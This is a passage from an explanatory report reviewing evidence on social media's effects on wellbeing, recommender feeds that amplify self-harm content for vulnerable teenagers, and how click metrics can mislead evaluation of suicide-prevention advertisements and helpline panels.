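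The experiment cannot show that this benefit came from avoiding engagement-based ranking. Some participants let the researchers track their phone use, and most of the time they saved went to other apps. People who quit Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total app use fell by only 9 minutes. Those who quit Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day, with no clear fall in total use. They spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other services, several of which also rank by predicted engagement. If engagement ranking were equally harmful everywhere, moving from one ranked feed to another would bring no benefit. The gains must come from differences between the apps or, for Facebook, partly from time away from the phone.

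Research on Facebook's early years gives another reason to separate a platform's effects from those of its ranking. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the site's gradual arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to estimate its effect on students, and found that it worsened their mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Feed ranking cannot have been the cause, because Facebook had no news feed at the time. Whatever the cause was, perhaps comparison with other students, it could still be harming users of today's platforms, alongside any effect of the ranking.

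### Meta's unpublished study

Meta's scientists ran their own deactivation study with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, in a project code-named Mercury, according to a court filing reported by Carrier Management (2025). The study became public through a lawsuit that US school districts brought against several platforms. People who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others, according to internal documents cited in the filing. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company.

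Some employees disagreed with that explanation. One researcher allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). Another feared that staying silent would resemble the tobacco industry hiding what it knew about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller account on social media, which Morris quotes in *Allegations against Meta*, he argued that the study showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He suggested the company was disappointed that the researchers had failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs about a treatment change how they feel.

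Participants' expectations are a serious problem for any deactivation study. Nobody can quit Facebook without knowing it, so researchers cannot give half the participants a placebo. Someone who has read for years that social media causes anxiety may expect to feel calmer without it, and so report feeling calmer. But Stone's description also fits a real effect. People whom Facebook makes miserable are likely to have noticed, so they would believe it was bad for them and would also feel better after leaving. Meta would have needed more research to tell the two explanations apart, such as a trial that varied what participants were told to expect.

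The news reports give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so Mercury adds little to what is known about how much quitting helps. It found an effect in the same direction as the 2020 election experiment, which several Meta employees worked on and in which the outside academics had the final say over the analysis. Participants' expectations could have influenced their answers in that experiment too. The control group also deactivated for a week, which should reduce this problem, but Allcott and colleagues accept that they cannot rule it out.

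### The case that the average effect is tiny

Researchers who doubt that social media does much harm on average can point to the smaller effects found in larger experiments. Allcott, Gentzkow and their co-authors found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations, and the highest estimate came from a study of only 140 people. The average, weighted towards the more precise studies, was 0.11. The 2020 experiment had about 20 times as many participants as the largest earlier one and found roughly half that average benefit for Facebook, and less for Instagram.

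The Instagram result is also statistically fragile. Reason (2025) stresses that it is no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. When researchers test many outcomes, some will look significant by chance, so they demand stronger evidence for each. The 2020 project had 61 such outcomes, most of them political. If Instagram had no effect, the chance of seeing a result at least this large would be 1.6 per cent before the correction, and the corrected figure is 14 per cent. A reader who cared only about mood from the start could defend using the uncorrected figure. But the researchers had committed in advance to the stricter test, which the Facebook result passed easily and the Instagram result failed.

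The choice of participants may also exaggerate the benefit of leaving Facebook. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and everyone who took part was willing to leave for $25 a week. Those who get the most from Facebook, such as a parent who uses it to stay in touch with children abroad, would probably have refused, and leaving could make them worse off. But people who feel unable to stop may also have refused, which could lead the experiment to understate the benefit.

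Sceptics can also point out that much of the public alarm rests on surveys that did not assign anyone at random. Hundreds of studies have compared the mood of heavy and light users, or followed the same people over time, but unhappy people may use social media more because they are unhappy. When Allcott and colleagues applied these methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Such surveys are therefore poor evidence of either harm or safety.

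The sceptical case is stronger still for ranking itself. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed users' feeds for months, and their wellbeing did not change. No trial of comparable length supports the claim that engagement ranking substantially lowers the average adult's wellbeing.

This case is persuasive about the size of the average effect on adults over a few weeks or months, but less so as an argument that ranking has no effect. If quitting Facebook entirely improves wellbeing by 0.06, a better ranking might plausibly improve it by a third of that, or 0.02. The Challenge had a standard error of 0.019 on wellbeing, so it would usually fail to detect an effect of that size. Experiments on individuals also can't detect effects that depend on everyone changing at once. Someone who leaves Instagram still has friends who use it, and someone with a calmer feed still reads posts written to succeed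 under the old ranking.

It is uncertain how far the results on either side apply elsewhere. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* criticises the 2020 studies for cautioning against generalising beyond their sample and period while suggesting that the results can inform views about other elections. This criticism applies equally to the null and positive findings. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and Western Europe. New York University's CSMaP has run pilots for its *Deactivation Experiment* with 894 people in three countries and plans a global trial.

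### What an average can hide

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could arise in many ways. Everyone might gain 0.06 from quitting Facebook. Or 6 per cent of people might gain a full standard deviation, a major improvement in their lives, while the rest gain nothing. Or 10 per cent might gain 1.5 while the other 90 per cent each lose 0.1 because they miss their friends. Researchers cannot observe how the same person would have felt both with and without Facebook over the same weeks, so they cannot tell from the experiment who gained and who lost.

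In the 2020 experiment, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from quitting Instagram, more than twice as much as any other age and sex group. This fits a common worry about the app, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences among the four groups fell just short of statistical significance. Quitting Facebook, by contrast, produced larger gains among people over 35 than among younger people.

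The evidence on people who were already unhappy is mixed. They benefited more from quitting in the 2018 experiment, but the far larger 2020 experiment found no significant difference in benefit between the unhappier and happier halves of its sample. We can learn little from this comparison about people in crisis, because the unhappier half of a group of Facebook users is mostly people who are somewhat less happy than average.

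These trials cannot detect very rare harms. Suppose that something about Facebook caused one user in 10,000 to attempt suicide during the six weeks. The group that quit had about 5,400 people, so quitting would prevent about half an attempt on average, which is too few for any analysis to detect. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 100,000 attempts.

That a trial could miss such harm is not evidence that the harm exists. The results would be just as likely if the platform caused no such harm, or if it prevented some suicide attempts by connecting lonely people with friends. Almost any product with a small average effect could cause rare but catastrophic harm, so the possibility alone is not evidence against a particular product. Evidence has to come from research that starts with the people at risk, such as audits of what platforms recommend to accounts that linger on self-harm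 posts.

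## What do recommenders show a person who lingers on self-harm content?

When a user lingers on posts about depression, self-harm or suicide, TikTok and Instagram recommend more of them. On TikTok, auditors have seen this happen in under an hour. Few teenagers report feeds as extreme as those of the most heavily primed audit accounts, but teenagers who are already unhappy report seeing far more of this material than others.

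### How a low mood can fill a feed

Maëlle, an 18-year-old from France, joined TikTok in early 2021 to swap funny videos with a friend. Bullying at school had left her struggling. She recalls in Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) that a song about the singer's dark moments kept appearing in her feed and that its lyrics touched her. Her feed then filled with depressive and self-harm content.

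A recommender system can show someone more and more sad posts without having any information about their mood. A person who feels low pauses on a sad post. The system records the pause, predicts more interest in similar posts and ranks them higher. The person now sees more sad posts and pauses on more of them, which the system treats as further evidence of interest.

In a simplified version, each topic's share of tomorrow's feed equals its share of today's pauses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 posts are sad at first, and that the user pauses on 60 per cent of sad posts and 20 per cent of the others.

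| Day | Sad posts per 100 shown | Pauses on sad posts | Pauses on other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 | 32 | 19 | 14 |
| 4 | 59 | 35 | 8 |
| 5 | 81 | 49 | 4 |

In the table, the user's habits are the same every day. Suppose instead that the user's mood lifts on day 5 and they start pausing on 20 per cent of posts of every kind. Sad posts still make up 81 per cent of what the user sees, so they get 81 per cent of the pauses and their share of the feed stays the same. It falls only if the user pauses on sad posts less often than on other posts. Real feeds mix in other topics and popular posts, so sad posts rarely take up this much of them.

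Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) reports the experience of "Luis", a student in Manila with bipolar disorder. He said that his interests changed with his mood, but that TikTok kept showing him the sad videos he had watched when he was low, even on days when he felt happy.

People pause on a self-harm post for different reasons. One viewer recognises her own feelings in it, another is worried about a friend, a third hopes to learn how somebody recovered, and a fourth is shocked. If all four pause for the same time, the system receives the same signal from each, and it may correctly predict that each will pause again. But it is a mistake to treat the pause as a reason to show them more, because the next post could harm some of them.

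The table also leaves out any effect of sad posts on the user's mood. If the posts lower it, the user will pause more often and the feed will fill with sad posts faster. Researchers can use automated accounts to test whether pauses bring more sad posts, but these accounts have no mood, so evidence that the posts deepen distress has to come from people.

### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At the end of her inquest in September 2022, senior coroner Andrew Walker concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He said it would not be "safe" to conclude that her death was suicide (Malay Mail, 2023).

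In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, which he sent to the government and the platforms that October, Walker wrote that the platforms' algorithms led in some circumstances to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, "some of which were selected and provided without Molly requesting them". Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. Walker found it likely that this material had harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

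With that wording, Walker treated the content as a contributing cause alongside Molly's existing depressive illness, without ranking the causes or saying that she would have lived without the posts. He also attributed the harm to the material as a whole, though the platforms had chosen only part of it for her. An inquest cannot determine legal liability, although campaigners often say this one held the platforms responsible.

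The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity founded by Molly's family and friends, described the inquest evidence in a submission to Ofcom, the British communications regulator. It said that Molly engaged with about 16,300 images on Instagram in her last six months, and that about 2,100 of them, or 13 per cent, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. She viewed suicide-related material on 84 of 183 days. Pinterest used prompts, notifications and emails to encourage her to look at more. One email, sent after her death, recommended sad quotations about depression.

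The 13 per cent figure is a share of the images Molly engaged with, so it may be higher or lower than the share in her feed. Meta, which owns Instagram, did not give the court records of what it had recommended to her, what she had searched for or how long she had spent on the app. Her family's lawyers estimated that Meta's evidence covered only 5 to 10 per cent of what she saw on the app. She also followed 846 accounts, so some of the material may have come from accounts she chose to follow. An average over six months can also hide the binges that Walker emphasised.

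Meta and Pinterest admitted at the inquest that Molly had seen posts that broke their rules. But Meta's representative also called the content she saw "nuanced and complicated", as Amnesty International notes, and argued that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. After the companies replied to Walker's report, Molly's father, Ian Russell, told a news agency that he was disappointed, particularly with Meta.

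### What audit accounts were shown

Researchers run audit accounts to record what a platform recommends in response to scripted behaviour. For *Driven into the Darkness*, Amnesty International and its technical partners set up 40 automated TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. Each account scrolled for just under an hour a day for ten days and watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a fixed list. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the end, leaving 31 for the analysis.

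This audit compared accounts with different interests. In the United States, when accounts rewatched only videos about mental health, such videos rose to between 40 and 55 per cent of their recommendations within five to eight days. When accounts also rewatched videos about subjects such as pets, travel and comedy, mental-health videos stayed below 1 per cent. The list of general terms was about three times as long as the list of mental-health terms, so TikTok had many other interests on which to base its recommendations. A teenager with varied viewing habits may therefore never get a feed with so many mental-health videos. Depression often narrows a person's interests, which could leave the system with few other subjects to recommend.

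Amnesty also tested whether feeds become more extreme. Halfway through, some accounts began rewatching only videos with terms that suggested overt depression or self-harm. In the United States, the amount of mental-health content in their feeds then fell, because TikTok was recommending very few videos with those terms, which left the accounts little to rewatch. This is evidence that feeds do not inevitably become more extreme, but it is not conclusive, because some of the most extreme videos had no hashtags or descriptions that an automated account could recognise.

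Reviewers examined 540 of the videos, drawn from four accounts on days one, six and ten. The share they considered potentially harmful rose from 17 per cent on day one to 44 per cent on day ten. Of the 147 videos in this broad category, 68 showed people discussing their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 20 glamorised or trivialised such problems, encouraged self-harm or suicide, or mentioned plans or methods. Amnesty included the milder videos because it was concerned about their effect in large numbers, a reasonable concern that the audit could not test.

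The Molly Rose Foundation's audits produced higher figures from more heavily primed accounts. Its *Preventable yet pervasive* (2023) classed 99 of 100 Instagram Reels, the platform's short videos, as harmful. For the follow-up, *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), researchers used accounts that were registered to a 15-year-old girl and had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. They watched 300 Reels and 342 TikTok videos in succession, and classed 97 per cent of the Reels and 96 per cent of the TikTok videos as likely to be harmful.

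These percentages also depend on a broad definition of harm, which includes posts about intense misery that pose a risk mainly when seen in large numbers. Of the harmful TikTok videos, 55 per cent referred to thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 16 per cent to suicide methods, according to Molly Rose Foundation's *Suicide and self-harm content still recommended ‘at industrial scale’*. The charity acknowledges that the audit doesn't represent what a typical child with these interests would see. The audit does show that neither platform stopped a child's account from receiving an almost unbroken run of such posts.

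The researchers also found that both platforms had added an option to reject a recommendation, as Ofcom required, and an option to request more. When the researchers asked for more posts like one about suicidal thoughts, the app told them to expect similar content for the next 30 days. On TikTok, AI-generated search suggestions appeared beside videos and led to more posts about suicide and self-harm.

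Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, responded in a radio interview to examples from the 2023 audit. He said that anyone who scours a platform will find images they think should not be there, and that people acting in good faith disagree about where to draw the line. This is a fair objection to the part of the audit in which researchers collected popular posts from hashtags known for suicide and self-harm. It is less persuasive about the Reels, which Instagram's autoplay selected.

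*Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* examined how little lingering on sad or depressive videos it takes for TikTok to recommend more of them. Researchers set up 12 new TikTok accounts that appeared to be in France. They copied the viewing history of a manually run account onto most of them, and had the rest watch only harmless videos for comparison. They then collected at least 201 recommendations for each account without sending TikTok any further signals. When sad or depressive videos that the account had watched made up 4.9 per cent of the copied history, such videos made up almost 13 per cent of the new recommendations. When they made up 7.6 per cent of the history, their share of the recommendations was 16 per cent.

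The original account had rewatched videos about sadness or mental health and skipped everything else, so sad videos took up far more than 4.9 per cent of its viewing time, which helps explain the increase. TikTok responded less strongly to videos about self-harm and suicide. Moderation may have limited the supply of such videos, but the audit could not establish the cause.

Amnesty International also ran three accounts by hand. Within 20 minutes their feeds consisted almost entirely of mental-health videos, and within three hours all three feeds had shown people expressing suicidal thoughts. TikTok had told European regulators that it prevents concentrations of content about topics such as sadness, loneliness and hopelessness, but the researchers saw no sign of this. The company did not comment on the findings before publication. In reply to the earlier audit, it had said that it interrupts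 repetitive patterns, lets users refresh their feeds and directs some searches to sources of help.

Platforms' safety settings have not reliably prevented exposure either. People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026) reports that TikTok showed posts glorifying suicide, self-harm and anorexia to new British accounts registered to 13-year-olds with Restricted Mode on. The test, by a campaign group, used only four accounts. The BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* reports a broader test of Instagram's protections for teenagers, in which child safety groups and researchers judged 30 of 47 tools ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the findings.

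### Does it matter if the person was looking for help?

Searching for "depression help" indicates a person's motive in a way that pausing on a video cannot. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested whether TikTok's recommendations reflect this difference. They ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help or advice. An AI model then determined how long each account watched each video. Some accounts watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped them and watched other videos for longer, and the rest watched every video for six to eight seconds.

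Viewing time affected recommendations much more than search terms did. About 45 per cent of the videos recommended to accounts that lingered on mental-health content were about mental health, whichever phrases they had searched for. The figure was 11 to 13 per cent for accounts that skipped such videos and 16 to 20 per cent for accounts that watched everything equally.

The search did affect what kind of mental-health videos appeared. Among the accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help saw more supportive than harmful videos, and those that had expressed distress saw the reverse. Both groups still received potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm. The largest categories of harmful video were milder ones that encouraged people to diagnose themselves or promoted "toxic positivity", which means insisting on cheerfulness whatever the circumstances.

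Jamie and colleagues interpret the videos that remained in the other accounts' feeds as a lasting effect of a single search. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it included no accounts that had never made a search. TikTok may show some of those videos to everybody, especially since the researchers counted anything about coping or psychological wellbeing as mental-health content. The comparison between lingering and skipping is stronger, because accounts that had made the same searches ended up with very different feeds.

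### How often do teenagers see this material?

Audit accounts show what a recommender can do in response to behaviour that researchers chose, but not how many people behave that way. Most were used more narrowly than the account of a real teenager, who also watches football and messages friends. The audits may also understate the effect on some users, because most of the accounts did not like, comment on or share anything.

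Surveys of real users help fill this gap. *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (Molly Rose Foundation, 2026) reports a research company's survey of 1,825 British pupils aged 13 to 17, carried out in April and May 2026. The pupils reported what they had seen on six platforms in the past week and completed a standard wellbeing questionnaire. The table gives the percentage who recalled seeing "high risk" content on each theme.

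| Theme | All pupils | Low wellbeing | High wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and low mood | 26% | 48% | 8% |
| Self-harm | 13% | 25% | 5% |
| Eating disorders | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| Suicide | 8% | 18% | 2% |
| Any of these | 34% | 57% | 15% |

The overall figure had been 37 per cent in summer 2025, just before Ofcom's child-safety codes took effect. A different company carried out that survey, so the small fall may not reflect a real change.

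Heavy exposure was much rarer. Five per cent of pupils had seen content that encouraged or promoted suicide, and 22 per cent of those had seen it at least ten times on a single platform. That is about 11 pupils in a school of 1,000. Feeds like those in the foundation's audits are therefore unusual, but not rare enough for a regulator to dismiss as a product of the audit method. School surveys may miss some of the pupils most at risk, because severe distress can keep them at home.

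About 60 per cent of those who had seen potentially harmful content on each theme recalled seeing it in a recommended feed, twice as many as mentioned comments, the next most common source. Teenagers spend much of their time on these apps in recommended feeds, so the figure doesn't prove that the ranking favours such posts. But time alone doesn't explain why exposure differs between platforms. Among pupils who used a given app for 30 to 120 minutes, 30 per cent of TikTok users and 28 per cent of X users had seen high-risk content, compared with 13 per cent of Instagram users and 7 per cent of YouTube users.

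The feedback loop could explain the gap between unhappy and happy teenagers, but there are other possible explanations. Unhappy teenagers may search for such posts or follow friends who share them. They may also notice and remember sad posts that happier classmates would scroll past.

An internal Meta study relied less on memory, because its researchers examined the posts that teenagers had actually seen. They surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about whether Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then sampled what appeared in their feeds over three months. Those who regularly felt bad saw over three times as much "eating disorder adjacent" content as the others did, according to Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025). 段智恆's Chinese-language summary of the Reuters story gives the figures as 10.5 per cent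 of the posts seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, and 3.3 per cent for the others. The category covered posts that prominently displayed or judged people's bodies as well as posts about disordered eating, and none of the content broke Instagram's rules.

Meta's researchers stressed that they had found a correlation, and that some of the teenagers might have sought the posts out. Seeing the posts may have made teenagers feel worse, those who already felt bad may have lingered on them, or both. The study still found the association in real feeds. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that Meta was working to match what teenagers see to the standard of a PG-13 film.

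Data donated by users could combine the realism of a survey with the accuracy of a log. For *What the tech giants don't want you to know*, the Danish consultancy Analyse & Tal asked users of three platforms to donate their records. This method works only if platforms release the data. TikTok and YouTube provided large amounts, but the researchers could not access Instagram's feed.

### Help and harm in the same communities

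People also find support online from others who share their difficulties. Someone who has hidden self-harm from family and friends may first learn there that others have felt the same and recovered. Amnesty International acknowledges that TikTok can give people with mental-health problems a sense of community, and can give useful information to those with no access to care. Psychologists disagree about whether the benefits of mental-health posts by non-experts outweigh the risks.

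*Pervasive-by-design* also recognises that peer support can be strongly protective. But it cites a 2023 systematic review of research on self-harm images, which found both harmful and protective effects, but mostly harmful ones. In another study it cites, a third of participants had harmed themselves in the same or a similar way after seeing self-harm on Instagram. Without a comparison group, that study cannot show how many would have harmed themselves anyway. The Molly Rose Foundation itself says that researchers do not yet know how strong any causal effect is.

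According to research cited in the same report, some teenagers treat the amount of harmful content they receive as a measure of their own mental health. A girl whose feed shows her many posts about despair may conclude that the app has detected something about her, even though it has recorded only that she paused on similar posts.

Some young people want to see less of this material but cannot. Amnesty International commissioned a French poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25, in which 69 per cent had tried to avoid toxic content on social media but only one in five reported succeeding. One mother told Amnesty that she had spent six months reporting videos to TikTok, and that about nine times in ten it replied that they broke no rule.

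Removing all posts about self-harm would cut people off from support, and removing only the harmful ones requires telling them apart from the supportive ones. Jamie and colleagues checked their AI model against one person's labels for 100 videos. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged videos that belong in a category with the share of that category the model finds, was about 65 per cent for harmful content and 64 per cent for supportive content. If the two kinds of error were equally common, about 35 in every 100 videos flagged as harmful would not be, and the model would miss about 35 in every 100 that were. The model worked from text such as captions, so a better one could probably make fewer errors by analysing sound and images.

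People also struggle to tell supportive content from harmful content. Amnesty International had three reviewers assess each video and used the majority view, because some clips were too short for their meaning to be clear. The same account of recovery can reassure one viewer and distress another, and one person may react differently from week to week. Even a helpline number is not a reliable sign that content is supportive. According to the Molly Rose Foundation, Meta's witness at the Russell inquest suggested that a particularly graphic video was safe to view because it included one.

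## Can clicks show whether crisis support works?

Clicks can show that people noticed an offer of help and wanted to see more, but not whether it helped them. A person may ring a helpline without clicking on anything, or may click and leave seconds later. Randomised trials that surveyed people afterwards give better evidence. In two of them, an improved prompt led more people to report using crisis services. None of these trials measured suicide attempts or deaths.

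Crisis-support content includes the helpline panels, prompts, advertisements and pages that services offer to people who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Researchers often judge it with three measures borrowed from advertising:

click rate = clicks ÷ times shown

conversion rate = conversions ÷ clicks

total conversion rate = conversions ÷ times shown

A conversion is any further action the designer counts as success, such as calling a helpline. If an advertisement appears 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks and 10 calls, its click rate is 5 per cent, its conversion rate is 20 per cent and its total conversion rate is 1 per cent.

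### Calls that leave no click

In 2010, search engines began adding helpline panels to the results of suicide-related searches. Suppose one tests two designs, showing each 1,000 times. Panel A shows the helpline's number in large type. Panel B has only a "Get help" button, which leads to a page with the number. The figures below are invented.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 5 | 60 |
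| Click rate | 0.5% | 6% |
| Calls to the helpline | 20 | 15 |

Panel B would win an A/B test on clicks, although panel A produced more calls. Panel B gets more clicks because people have to click to see the number, and some of them give up before they reach it.

Click rates also measure clicks per showing rather than per person. Someone who searches about suicide on many evenings will see the panel every time, but may need to contact the helpline only once. If 100 people each see a panel 20 times in a year, and 34 of them click through to the helpline once, the click rate is 1.7 per cent (34 clicks in 2,000 showings), even though about a third of the people clicked through.

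*Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) analysed anonymous Bing searches from the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan to find out what people do after seeing a helpline panel. Later, 38.6 per cent of people who clicked on the panel made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1 per cent of those who didn't click. If clicking made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 42 per cent of the time (P = .42).

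This is weak evidence that panels don't work. The data don't include phone calls, so a person who read the number and called it looks the same as one who ignored the panel. People also chose whether to click, and those who did may have already been more distressed or more willing to accept help. The study's test statistics imply that only about 770 of nearly 50,000 people clicked, so the true difference could be anywhere from five percentage points fewer later searches to two points more.

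People who had searched for "kill myself" were less likely than others to search for suicide methods over the following week. Cheng and Yom-Tov suggest that these people may have found what they needed the first time, or may have harmed themselves. Because either could reduce later searches, designers can't use a drop in those searches to judge whether a panel is working.

The researchers also compared search engines. At the time, Google showed panels in all four places and Bing only in the United States and Britain. If panels discouraged further searches, Google's users in Hong Kong and Taiwan should have made fewer than Bing's users there, but the study found no significant difference. This comparison has the advantage of not depending on who clicked, but people who choose Bing may differ from those who choose Google, and the Hong Kong percentages fit a sample of only about 50 people.

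Counting calls to the helpline would be more informative than counting clicks, but little such evidence is public. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) mentions American reports that panels raised calls by 10 per cent in some instances. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, Côté and Lane (2024) knew of no published data on how Google's panel affects helpline use worldwide. To collect such data without identifying anyone, a helpline could put a different phone number on each version of a panel and count the calls to each number.

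### Advertising to people who search about suicide

A charity or health service can also buy an advertisement that appears above the search results when someone types a chosen phrase. Onie and colleagues ran one in the United States for 16 days in 2019, using 28 phrases related to suicide. The advertisement linked to a simple page with a link to the national helpline. Google showed it 16,505 times, and it received 664 clicks and led to 101 calls, at $13.57 per call.

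A call is a far better outcome than a click, because the person has at least tried to reach someone. The campaign shows that some people will call through an advertisement, but it had no control group, so it doesn't show how many extra calls the advertisement produced. Google was probably already showing its own helpline panel for many of these searches, and some callers might have used that instead. The researchers argue that where no panel appeared, the advertisement led people to help they would not otherwise have sought. This is too strong, since those people could have found the helpline further down the results.

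In March 2022 the team ran a larger campaign in Australia for people who were thinking about suicide but not necessarily in immediate crisis. People who had been suicidal helped design the new page, which offered personal stories, calming activities and links to several services. The researchers grouped the searches that triggered the advertisement. Low-risk searches expressed distress without mentioning suicide ("feeling so alone"), high-risk searches expressed suicidal thoughts ("I want to die"), and help-seeking searches asked for support ("suicide help").

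People who made high-risk searches clicked on advertisements least often, at a rate of 3.50 per cent, compared with 5.11 per cent for low-risk searches and 6.33 per cent for help-seeking ones. But 31 per cent of the high-risk searchers who clicked went on to a conversion, compared with 22 per cent of the low-risk searchers who did. The total conversion rates per advertisement shown were therefore almost identical, at 1.10 per cent for high-risk searches and 1.12 per cent for low-risk ones. A campaign manager who looked only at clicks would miss this and think that the advertisements were much less useful to high-risk searchers.

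A campaign that encouraged American veterans to store firearms securely had a much wider gap in click rates. *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* (Teo, Rice and Newell, 2026) reports a click rate of 30.0 per cent when people searched for general information about the Department of Veterans Affairs, such as the nearest clinic, and 1.3 per cent when their searches expressed suicidal thoughts. Teo and colleagues suggest that general searches may be a good "side door" for reaching veterans who are not in acute crisis. That is reasonable for a message about firearm storage, because it is best to act on it before a crisis. Some people may have clicked by mistake, though, expecting the department's main website. And if the department had allocated its spending by click rate, it would have moved the advertisements away from the people in most danger.

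### Two minutes as a measure of help

The Australian campaign recorded 1,419 conversions from 6,227 clicks. Onie and colleagues counted a conversion if a visitor pressed the "get help" button, downloaded a file, clicked a link to call a service, or spent more than two minutes on the site. The published total combines all four, so readers can't tell from it how many people sought help from a service.

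Two minutes on a page is a proxy for whether the page helped, with the same weaknesses as the dwell time that news sites once used to detect clickbait. One visitor may spend two minutes reading a story that makes her feel less alone, while another leaves the page open and walks away. A third may find a helpline number in 30 seconds, call it from another phone and close the page. Under the study's rules, the first two visitors count as successes and the third may count as a failure.

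This definition also makes the campaign hard to compare with others. The researchers report that its total conversion rate was nearly ten times the average for online advertising and about twice that of the American campaign. But the American campaign counted only calls, and commercial advertisers define success in their own ways. Some of the difference may come from counting easier actions.

The same campaign tested whether age-tailored pages worked better than a general one. Google's testing tool randomly sent visitors either to the general page or to a version for their estimated age group: 18 to 24, 25 to 44, or 45 and over. Among visitors who had made low-risk searches, the conversion rate was 20.3 per cent for the tailored pages and 23.9 per cent for the general page. The tool found no significant difference for the other types of search, which had far fewer visitors. The team had expected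 tailoring to help, because people of different ages had expressed clear and different preferences when they helped design the pages.

Chance is unlikely to explain the result for low-risk searches (P = .004), but the randomisation may not have worked. The tool was supposed to divide visitors equally, yet the study reports 3,093 low-risk clicks for the tailored pages and 2,440 for the general page. That imbalance is far too large to be due to chance, and whatever caused it may also have affected which people saw each version. The trial does not support age tailoring, but it is not firm evidence that tailoring does harm.

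### Should an advertisement mention suicide?

The Australian team's advisers with personal experience of suicidal thoughts disagreed about whether to use the word "suicide". Some thought it would put off people who didn't yet recognise their thoughts as suicidal. Others thought it would reduce stigma and make clear who the service was for.

In *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language*, Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) tested both views. They wrote three pairs of advertisements, closely matched in length and content. One advertisement in each pair mentioned suicide in its opening, for example by asking "Are you feeling suicidal?", and the other mentioned only support. The advertisements that didn't mention suicide ran in the March 2022 campaign, and the explicit ones ran for 11 days that August.

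| Type of search | Click rate, suicide not mentioned | Click rate, suicide mentioned | Total conversion rate, not mentioned | Total conversion rate, mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 5.11% | 2.77% | 1.12% | 0.59% |
| High-risk | 3.50% | 4.93% | 1.10% | 2.13% |
| Help-seeking | 6.33% | 8.85% | 1.88% | 2.23% |
| All searches | 5.15% | 3.15% | 1.17% | 0.72% |

(The paper's paragraph on click rates swaps the percentages for high-risk and help-seeking searches. The order above matches its other results and the 2023 report on the same campaign.)

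The advertisements that avoided the word had a much higher pooled click rate (bottom row), so a company running an ordinary A/B test would show them to everyone. If the study's estimates are right, that would be the wrong choice for high-risk searches, where the explicit advertisements would produce about 213 conversions per 10,000 showings and the others about 110.

Replacing clicks with conversions would not prevent this mistake, because the pooled conversion rate is also higher for the advertisements that don't mention suicide. The mistake comes from combining the groups, since low-risk searches made up about nine in ten showings and so almost entirely determine the overall result. Within the high-risk group, the explicit wording did better on both clicks and conversions, so a designer who examined that group separately would have reached the right decision with either measure.

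However, the evidence for the high-risk group is limited. The explicit advertisements received only 44 clicks and 19 conversions from high-risk searches. They would have received about 10 conversions at the other advertisements' rate, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra conversions, some of which may have been two-minute visits. The difference in total conversions is statistically significant (P = .02), while the difference in clicks falls just short (P = .052). For help-seeking searches, the explicit wording significantly increased clicks but not total conversions.

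The researchers also ran the two sets of advertisements five months apart and did not assign people to them at random. A news story, the season or a change in how Google matches searches could have affected the results. A general fall in engagement between March and August can't easily explain them, because it should have lowered the rates for every type of search, but the rates for high-risk and help-seeking searches rose. The mix of people making each type of search could also have changed. Running both versions at once, with random assignment, would be a cheap way to rule out these explanations.

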